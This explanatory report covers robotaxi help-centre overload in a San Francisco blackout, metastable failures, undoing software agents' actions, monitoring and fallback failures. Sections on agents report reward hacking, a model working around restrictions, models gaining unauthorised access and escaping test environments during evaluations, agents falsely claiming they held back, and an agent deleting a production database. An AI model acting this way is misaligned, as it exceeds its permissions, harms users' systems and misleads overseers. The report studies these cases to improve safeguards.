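Emergency staff had little time to spare. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Dispatchers still placed 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in all, most of it on hold, the city believes. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed its hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The overload therefore made it harder for the city to tell Waymo which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine.

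In Woods's terms, Waymo borrowed capacity from a neighbour, the first responders, who were close to saturation because of the same blackout. A blackout that strands robotaxis also traps people in lifts and sets off fire alarms. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising automated vehicles. At the supervisors' hearing in March 2026, Waymo accepted that it relied too much on them to remove its cars.

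### Where the accounts differ

Waymo and the city counted different things in their filings. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to proceed, such as an answer from a remote agent. The city identified 42 separate incidents from calls and staff reports between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several robotaxis, and seven involved cars blocking the city's buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is far too low, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

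Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. The two filings cover slightly different periods and neither lists all the vehicles, so outsiders can't reconcile the numbers.

The 829 robotaxis in the area made the 1,593 stops, an average of about two each, but SFCTA's summary of the hearing mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights. A car might have been waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a congested merge, or reacting to erratic drivers. Without a count from an ordinary Saturday, nobody can determine how many of the stops the blackout caused.

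More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the stops lasted, so a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away would count as resolved. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

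During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. According to the SFMTA filing, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

### A queue of 829 cars

A simple calculation shows how a help centre can go from comfortable to overwhelmed. It uses a finite-source queue, a model in which a fixed number of machines alternate between working and waiting for service. Let N be the number of cars, Z the time a car drives between requests, S the time an agent needs for an answer, and c the number of agents. The agents can give at most c ÷ S answers a minute. When requests exceed that rate, all the agents are always busy, and the average wait before an agent picks up a request is:

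W = N × S ÷ c − Z − S

The number of cars comes from Waymo's filing. Waymo has not published how many agents it had on duty in December, so the example uses the roughly 70 on duty worldwide in February 2026. It also assumes that an answer takes 30 seconds and that a car drives for 2 minutes between requests.

If every answer came at once, each car would send a request every 2.5 minutes, which makes 332 requests a minute. The agents can clear only 140. Each car therefore gets an answer every 829 ÷ 140 = 5.9 minutes, and the wait is:

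5.9 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.4 minutes

At any moment about 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 479 are waiting for one. Two-thirds of the fleet is standing still, even though no car is broken and every agent is working at full speed.

The next table changes only the number of cars. It assumes that driving and answering times vary randomly around their averages.

| Cars in the blackout | How busy the agents are | Average wait |
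|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | Practically none |
| 200 | 57% | Practically none |
| 300 | 86% | Less than 1 second |
| 350 | 97% | About 4 seconds |
| 400 | Practically 100% | 21 seconds |
| 829 | 100% | 3.4 minutes |

This pattern is decompensation. A manager who watches only the waiting time will see almost no change until about 350 cars need help, and after that each extra car adds to everyone's delay. The middle column gives a much earlier warning, as the autopilot's effort would have done in the icing example.

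The example differs from the real evening in three ways. It puts all 829 cars on the road at once, although Waymo's figure includes cars that were in the area only briefly. It gives San Francisco every agent Waymo had in the world, although cars in other cities needed some of them. It also has every car send requests far more often than the real ones probably did. At 140 answers a minute, the agents would handle 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo reported that the real fleet crossed just over 7,000 dark junctions in the whole day and asked for confirmation at only some of them.

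Even if all 7,000 crossings had fallen within two hours and each had needed one answer, the agents would have received about 58 requests a minute, which 70 agents could easily handle at 30 seconds each. Since a backlog did form, there were probably far fewer agents available for San Francisco, or answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars were sending many requests about other things, such as the traffic jams around them. At 58 requests a minute, a queue starts to build if only 29 agents are free and each answer takes 30 seconds, or if 70 agents need more than 72 seconds per answer. Waymo would not tell the supervisors its ratio of agents to cars, so outsiders can't determine which explanation is right.

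### Overload that outlasts its cause

A queue like this may not shrink once demand falls. Engineers who run large computer services have found that overload sometimes continues long after its original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this a metastable failure and proposed a common framework for cases that engineers had treated as separate problems.

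The usual cause is the retry. A program that gets no answer from a server within a set time sends its request again. This works well when the message was lost, but when the server is slow because it is overloaded, every retry adds to its load.

Charapko (2024) illustrates the effect with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. A short spike pushes it over its limit. The spike ends, but the server stays overloaded, and it recovers only after the normal load falls below 500. One simple assumption that produces these numbers is that programs send every request twice while the server is overloaded:

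750 × 2 = 1,500, which is more than 1,000

500 × 2 = 1,000, which the server can just handle

With a load of 750, the server can therefore either run smoothly or stay jammed, depending on whether something has disturbed it. Below 500, it always recovers. Between 500 and 1,000, it is vulnerable, meaning that it works until a large enough disturbance jams it.

Operators run their systems in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache then loses its contents, the database gets ten times what it can handle. If its answers arrive too late to refill the cache, the overload will continue.

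Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Retries kept the overload going in more than half the cases, and the longest outage lasted over three days. The researchers relied on their own judgement where reports were vague, and companies publish reports mainly about severe outages, so the survey can't show how common these failures are overall.

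Brooker (2021) thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of the pattern, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such problems. That makes it more plausible that robot fleets could suffer from them too.

Suppose that each car in the queue example repeats its request after waiting for a minute, and that an agent later spends 30 seconds on the duplicate. With 300 cars and no backlog, answers come almost at once and nobody sends duplicates. But if a backlog already exists, half of the agents' work goes into duplicates, and they give only 70 useful answers a minute. The wait is then:

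300 ÷ 70 − 2.5 = 1.8 minutes

This is longer than a minute, so the cars keep sending duplicate requests, which sustain the backlog. The backlog clears only when fewer than 245 cars need help, although the same agents could have served about 350 if it had never formed.

There is no evidence that Waymo's cars repeat their requests like this, but a different feedback loop could have operated in the streets. Smith observed from images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may also need help, and its request would lengthen the queue that kept the car in front of it waiting. Smith also suspects, though he calls this speculation, that companies in the industry lack adequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle, and that this can create spiralling delays.

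It is unclear whether the San Francisco jam was metastable. The city got most of its reports after Waymo had suspended its service, which would fit a self-sustaining overload. But the power was still out in places the next day, so the trigger was still present, and bringing hundreds of cars home through gridlocked streets takes time anyway.

### More help, or fewer requests

The queue example also allows a rough comparison of remedies. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as before.

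| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 minutes |
| 140 agents instead of 70 | 28 seconds |
| Half of the cars withdrawn | 28 seconds |
| Answers in 15 seconds instead of 30 | 43 seconds |
| 4 minutes of driving between requests instead of 2 | 1 minute 25 seconds |
| 6 minutes of driving between requests | About a second |

A company could add agents, but it would need about 166 to keep up with 829 cars, and on most days more than half of them would have nothing to do. It could instead train other employees to step in during emergencies, or borrow agents from quieter regions. Both need preparation, and borrowed agents help only if the disaster has not affected them too. Hurrying the agents is cheaper, but a rushed agent is presumably more likely to give a wrong answer, as the agent in Austin did.

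Computer services mostly rely on load shedding, which means deliberately rejecting some work so that the rest finishes on time. Huang and colleagues found that engineers used it in over 55% of the incidents they studied. A server can drop a rejected request, but a robotaxi whose request for help is rejected remains in the junction unless it can safely continue or park by itself. The practical equivalent for a fleet is to turn down new passengers, which is less convenient for them but prevents requests for help that would otherwise follow.

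Sorting the requests by urgency is another option, which doesn't shorten the average wait but changes who has to wait. If a tenth of the requests in the example are urgent and agents answer these first, the urgent cars get help almost immediately, while the others wait about 3.8 minutes instead of 3.4. That extra delay would be worthwhile if one of the urgent cars is blocking an ambulance. Waymo told the supervisors that it has since created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. Triage requires the company to know which car is blocking what, and on the night of the blackout, dispatchers who were on hold had much of that information.

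Engineers can also prevent the extra requests that feed an overload. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews several methods. Programs can wait longer after each failed attempt, with some randomness so that they don't all retry at once. A circuit breaker stops sending traffic to a service that is failing. A retry budget caps retries as a share of total traffic. With a cap of 10%, Charapko's normal load of 750 could grow to only about 833, which the server can handle. The paper argues that engineers should look at the whole chain of services, not just single callers. If three services in a row each make up to three attempts, one request can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 at the end of the chain.

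Giving the cars shared context can reduce the number of requests they make. During the blackout, agents had to answer much the same question for one car after another, although a single report of the power cut could have answered much of it for all of them. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. The last two rows of the table show that this can be as effective as hiring many more people. But a mistake in shared information reaches every car in the region at once, so the cars still have to check each junction for themselves. A traffic light that comes back on inside the marked area is an easy case to overlook.

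Withdrawing the fleet early would also have helped, since halving the number of cars has the same effect as doubling the number of agents. The hard part is deciding early enough. Waymo has added an alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights surge. By the company's account, requests surged at about 5 p.m. and the suspension came at 5:55, so the alert might have gained less than an hour that day. The cars had been detecting dark lights since noon. An alert that counted those detections, or was linked to the utility's outage reports, could have warned Waymo several hours earlier, while traffic was still moving and the cars could drive home without much help. It would also cause some needless withdrawals, which would annoy passengers and cost money, but those mistakes are far easier to correct than blocking an ambulance.

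Models could help companies choose these thresholds in advance. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) investigates which combinations of queue size, arrival rate, service rate and retry policy make a retry storm possible. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services, because nobody could test every combination on a real service. The formulas narrow down the dangerous conditions, which the slower methods then examine in more detail. A similar approach might suit a robotaxi fleet, although its model would also have to include the streets, because waiting cars take up road space.

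### Plans and drills

In the SFMTA filing, the city asks regulators to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and update them as they add cars or expand into new areas. Companies would also have to disclose the number, duration and location of their stops to local authorities on request, and take part in tabletop exercises, followed by road exercises if a city asks for them. In reply to the commission's questions, Waymo said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. It cited the improvements it had already made, a round-the-clock team of incident managers, and more than 100 specialists who can support them.

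Waymo's improvements deal mainly with another blackout like the last one. The city is more worried about an earthquake, which could cut off power and phone networks, start fires and make some streets essential for evacuation. Smith points out that if all wireless communication had failed in December, the cars could not have received any remote help. In the queue example, this is the same as having no agents, so the cars would wait until the network came back, whatever the fleet's size. Better triage and a larger staff would not help, so the cars would need a way to leave the traffic lane on their own, as Smith's proposed standard for level 4 would require.

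A drill can reveal such gaps while little is at stake. Woods says some operators of large digital services accept small failures, even during important periods, because these show them their limits and give their staff practice in coordinating. A robotaxi company could run a similar test on a quiet night by simulating a blackout, taking half its agents off duty and having real dispatchers call the hotline. It could measure how long the dispatchers stay on hold and how many cars reach a kerb without an answer from anyone.

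## Limiting and undoing the actions of software agents

A software agent uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools such as databases, email or payment services. It often has no safe point to stop, whereas a robotaxi without a network connection can at least try to reach a kerb. If the agent halts halfway, the half-finished work remains. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. They cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported the failure, which left the user without a flight.

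When a software agent degrades, it should lose the ability to change things but still be able to read and report, much as a vehicle steps down to a degraded mode. Something also has to bring the agent's half-finished work into an acceptable state, and whether that is possible depends on what the agent did before it stopped.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

| Class | Meaning | Example | Sensible rule |
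|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Renaming a file | Allow it and log the old name |
| Compensable | Another action makes up for the effect, at some cost | Booking a hotel that charges for cancellation | Allow it up to a spending limit |
| Irreversible | Nothing the agent can do removes the effect | Sending an email | Ask first, or do it last |

An action's reversibility can change with time and circumstances. A deleted file is recoverable only while a backup exists. Designers can also make an action easier to undo, for instance by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes.

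*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar classification and requires explicit authorisation for any action that can't be compensated. Few systems seem to do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent often can't literally undo its effects on outside systems because it doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

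Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a way back before each action that would change something. People first write down what undoes each tool's effect and how completely, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a planned recovery is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min over u in π of φ(u)

Here π is the sequence of undo steps and u is one of them. Suppose an agent plans to change a seat, which it can undo perfectly (1), and book a hotel with a cancellation fee (0.7). The sequence scores 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so the gate blocks it. If the agent also planned to send an email, the score would be 0.

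Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. On airline tasks, the average score for completing the task rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two strongest. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six. Scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task scores don't directly measure prevented harm. A plausible explanation for the losses is that a customer who asks for an irreversible cancellation may really want it, so the agent fails if the gate refuses. Their software can also ask the user to confirm, which seems better suited to such cases, but they report comparative results only for refusals.

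### Checkpoints, repeats and compensation

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2011) distinguishes backward recovery, which returns a system to an earlier correct state, from forward recovery, which brings it to a new acceptable one. Backward recovery usually relies on a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the state. Restoring that copy is called a rollback.

Restoring a checkpoint undoes an error only if the checkpoint is older than the error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from model training. In February 2026, developers saw signs that a model had learned to collect rewards without doing the assigned tasks. They discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. If they had kept only the newest checkpoint, it would have contained the problem.

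Rollback restores only the data in the checkpoint. It can't recall a payment, and an agent that resumes from a checkpoint may make the same payment again. An agent may also repeat a payment without a rollback if it orders a transfer of £500 and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the transfer went through, and if it tries again, the recipient may get £1,000.

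The remedy is to make operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. "Set the delivery address to 5 High Street" is already idempotent, but "pay £500" isn't. To make the payment idempotent, the software around the agent gives the request a fixed identifier, such as "order 881, step 4", and uses it for every attempt. The payment service stores this identifier with the payment and answers any repeat with the stored result. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews such methods and concludes that a log for replaying steps is not enough by itself when the effects lie outside the system. The identifier should come from ordinary software, because a restarted language model may word the same request differently.

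Compensating transactions deal with effects that a rollback can't reach. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of shorter ones. The database system then guarantees that either all of them succeed or compensating transactions amend the part that was done. Suppose an agent books a flight (T₁) and a hotel (T₂), but the car booking (T₃) fails. If C₁ and C₂ are the cancellations, the sequence is:

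T₁, T₂, T₃ fails, C₂, C₁

Compensating for an action aims to bring the system to a consistent state, which may not be the state it was in before. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, use the example of a customer who returns a purchase. The shop may already have ordered a replacement from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. It has to decide whether to cancel that order, and whether to give a refund or store credit. An ordinary rollback would also have to undo every transaction that relied on the sale, directly or indirectly, whereas compensation leaves those transactions in place. Once compensation starts, it must run to completion, since a half-cancelled purchase could be worse than one that is fully cancelled or left alone.

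*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) puts this mechanism into the software around an agent. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and undoes the completed calls if neither works. It then gives the model a summary of what happened. The paper compares RAC with a plain agent, an agent given written recovery instructions, and *SagaLLM* (2025), which plans the work and its compensations in advance. The table gives successes in three runs.

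| Task | Plain agent | With instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, but the machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights, the last of which always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three runs are very few, and Perera and colleagues were testing their own system. They also had to modify SagaLLM's published code to make it work. When they switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four approaches failed every run of the flight task.

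RAC also makes the risky assumption that any tool for which it finds no compensating action has no side effects. This is correct for a search tool, but with an email tool RAC could report a clean rollback even though the messages had been delivered. POLAR makes the opposite assumption and blocks an action if it finds no way to undo it, which is safer but reduces the number of tasks completed.

### A database migration with an unexpected schema

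Suppose a company asks an agent to copy 200,000 customer records from an old database into a new one that isn't in use yet. The agent has the old database's schema (the layout of its tables and fields) and copies the records in batches of 10,000.

1. The agent has read-only access to the old database throughout. After each batch, a separate program saves a checkpoint of the new database where the agent can't alter it.
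2. A simple check compares every record with the expected schema.
3. In batch 8, after the agent has written 3,200 records, the check finds one with two marketing-consent fields instead of one. The agent's instructions don't cover this.
4. The permission system withdraws the agent's write access to the new database.
5. The separate program restores the checkpoint from the end of batch 7 and confirms that the new database contains exactly 70,000 records.
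6. The agent, which can still read, finds that 12,400 of the remaining records have the extra field, and that all of them came from a company bought in 2019.
7. It reports this, states that batch 8 has been undone, and asks which field is valid.
8. After someone has answered and renewed its write access, the agent starts batch 8 again.

The agent could have guessed and used the first consent field. The migration would have finished with the right number of records, and the company might have sent advertising to thousands of people who had refused it.

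The separate program is necessary because a read-only agent can't restore anything itself. The program also protects the checkpoints. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) mentions an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

An agent with read-only access can still do a lot. In the simulated environments that Liu and colleagues built, 365 of 541 tools only look up or verify information. But reading can cause harm. *SNARE* (2026) reports that all four coding agents given a database migration took unauthorised steps involving login credentials. A degraded mode should therefore also restrict what the agent can read.

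Recovery in this example would be harder if customers were already using the new database, because restoring the checkpoint would erase any address they had changed since the end of batch 7. The agent could better compensate by deleting only the 3,200 records from batch 8, provided it had labelled each record with its batch number. If the agent had also sent every migrated customer a welcome email, neither method could unsend those emails, so it should send them only after the whole migration has passed its checks.

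### Whether agents stop by themselves

In the example, a simple check and a permission system stop the agent. Many agents have to rely on the model's own judgement instead, and recent tests suggest this is a weak safeguard.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine and the other contains a single problem, such as a broken tool or two sources that contradict each other. An agent passes only if it completes the first version and, in the second, refuses or asks for clarification without taking the critical action, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, and the table shows five of them.

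| Model | All problems | Tool failure | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 76.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 67.5% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 25.1% | 26.7% |

No model did better overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models completed 81% of the good versions but held back correctly in only 59% of the others. They weren't noticeably more careful when the task involved changing something rather than writing a report.

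Some of the problems became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool's output and carried on anyway, so better detection alone would not have helped. In 2.6% of all runs with a problem, the agent took the critical action and then claimed that it had held back. An agent's report of the state it has left behind therefore has to be checked against the log of its tool calls. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models may do better.

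Ji and colleagues tested how agents handle vague instructions for maintaining live software, such as a request to delete "the old one" when several things fit. They wrote 69 tasks in 32 versions each and ran them on five combinations of model and agent software, with confirmation requests switched off. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the actions were safe, compared with only 9% for the vaguest targets. The agents were about as likely to act when the possible damage was greater, doing so in 64.0% of runs on shared or live systems and 65.5% on contained ones.

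How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the software around the model. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 32% of runs with OpenAI's Codex software and in 10.5% with another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a ready-made tool. Anthropic's Claude Code with a small model asked most often, in 44.5% of runs, and DeepSeek's model asked in 1.7%. These tests used mostly small models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest ones.

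Clear limits in an agent's instructions help prevent unrequested actions, at least in the cases researchers have tested. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that the study covered 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took unrequested actions in none of its runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The review suggests that the agent relied on the statement rather than inferring its limits from the task.

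Training may help too. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five gaps in each programming or database task and penalises both needless and missed questions. The paper reports that training on this score made agents better at asking questions and at completing the tasks.

### Monitoring whole sequences

A check on each action can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose a rule requires approval for deleting more than 100 records at once. An agent that deletes 90 records in each of 200 calls removes 18,000 without triggering the rule. A monitor that applies the same limit to a running total would stop the agent at the second call.

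Running totals only cover harms that someone has thought to count. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a broader kind of monitor. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

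OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that those they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This account comes from OpenAI itself and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

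False alarms matter because a long session contains so many actions. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the chance of at least one false alarm in 5,000 actions is:

1 − 0.999^5,000 = 99.3%

This assumes that the errors are independent. A monitor that sees the whole sequence has more context and might raise fewer false alarms, but it may react later, after an irreversible step. Users can't be expected to examine every alert carefully. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests.

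On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. That summer it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by reward.

By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or an improved monitor. It had added a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier acts sooner than a monitor that checks only completed steps, but it covers a narrower range of behaviour. Anthropic has not published how often the classifier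 is right.

Anthropic's advice to outside evaluators is also relevant to ordinary agents. It says evaluators should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false. Evaluators should also confirm beforehand that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. In a follow-up, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, and that it had added a test with no permitted solution.

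Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar points out that the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident.

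## Why fallbacks and monitors fail, and how to test them

Anthropic found that harmful behaviour can go unnoticed for months when nobody is monitoring, but a monitor and a fallback don't guarantee protection either. The fallback hardly ever runs, so it may contain a fault that nobody has found. It may also share a fault with the component it replaces. Or the monitor that should trigger it may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

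### Error handling that nobody tested

Some of the clearest statistics on rarely used code come from large data services, whose developers keep detailed records of failures. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs. These programs store or process data across many computers and should survive the loss of any one computer, but 48 of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

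In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error but then handled it incorrectly. Faulty error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

| What was wrong with the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| It shut down the whole system over a non-fatal error | 8% |
| Its developers had left it unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
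| It had another fault that would have appeared as soon as a test ran the code | 23% |
| It contained a more complex mistake | 34% |

Simple tests or code reviews would have caught the faults in the first four rows, which add up to 58%. In one case, an unfinished handler left jobs hanging across a cluster of 4,000 computers after a rare restart, and the user had to log in to every machine to clear them.

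The sample contains only failures, so it omits errors that the software handled correctly, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The 92% is therefore a share of catastrophes and does not measure how many error handlers are faulty. Robots differ from databases, but both contain recovery code that seldom runs in ordinary operation.

A fallback can also break after it has passed its first tests, for instance when someone updates software that it depends on. Suppose hidden faults arise at an average rate of λ per hour, and engineers test the fallback every T hours and repair what they find. If λT is small, the fallback is broken for about this share of the time:

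λT ÷ 2

If a fallback develops one hidden fault per 10,000 hours on average and is tested every 1,000 hours, it is broken about 5% of the time. Daily testing reduces this to 0.12%. If nobody ever tests it, it has a 63% chance of being broken after 10,000 hours. These estimates cover only faults that the test can reveal.

### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Amazon Web Services engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, which he defines as different mechanisms for achieving the same result. A fallback runs only in rare emergencies, so a bug in it can stay hidden for years, and by then the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works. Testing it is difficult because engineers would have to reproduce the emergency as well as the switch to the fallback. A fallback is also usually worse than the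 normal mechanism in some way, since engineers would otherwise use it all the time.

Gabrielson illustrates this with an outage in about 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which its web servers read from a cache. If the cache failed, the servers queried the database directly. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at around the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up and took the whole website down. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, so they stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds. Simulating the failure of a single cache would not have revealed the problem, because the database was overloaded only when caches failed on many machines at once.

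Amazon prefers to make the normal mechanism more reliable, send data to machines before they need it, or return an error and let the calling program handle it.

Runtime assurance depends on a fallback that works, because a moving machine can't return an error and leave the problem to someone else. If a car's planner fails at 90 kilometres an hour, something still has to steer and brake. Cutting the power is also a fallback, but sometimes a bad one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical interaction.

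Gabrielson says that if a fallback is essential, engineers should use it as often as possible in normal service, so that it becomes as reliable as the main mechanism. His advice about sending data in advance also suits vehicles, because a car that has already calculated and stored a path to a safe stop needs fewer working parts in an emergency.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Regular use doesn't help if the backup has the same fault as the component it replaces. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds into its flight sequence, although its backup had been running throughout. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains the cause.

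The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. One was active, and an identical one with the same software ran beside it, ready to take over. The failure went as follows:

1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this feature, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large.
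3. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut down its processor as specified.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data.
6. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

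The hardware in both units was working when they shut down. The specification required a shutdown after any software exception because its writers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a second unit can cover. Like Hakuto-R's rule for rejecting altimeter readings, the shutdown rule suited a broken part but was disastrous when the design assumption was wrong. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates.

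Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief.

The project simulated many complete flights, some with equipment failures, but used specially written software in place of the two inertial units. The engineers considered the real units already qualified, and the test set-up could not feed them signals as precise as those in flight. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought that a less precise test with the real units would have been better. After the crash, simulations with the units' software and the real trajectory reproduced the failure. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation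 of Inquiry Board report* lists planned remedies that include simulating real trajectories on the units' electronics and reviewing how the rocket manages double failures.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Ariane's designers could have given the backup different software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the machine runs them all and uses the majority answer. This works well if the programs rarely make the same mistake on the same input.

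*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

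If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. In fact this happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. One pair shows how strong the overlap could be. A program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so the expected overlap was:

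323 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.3 tests

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

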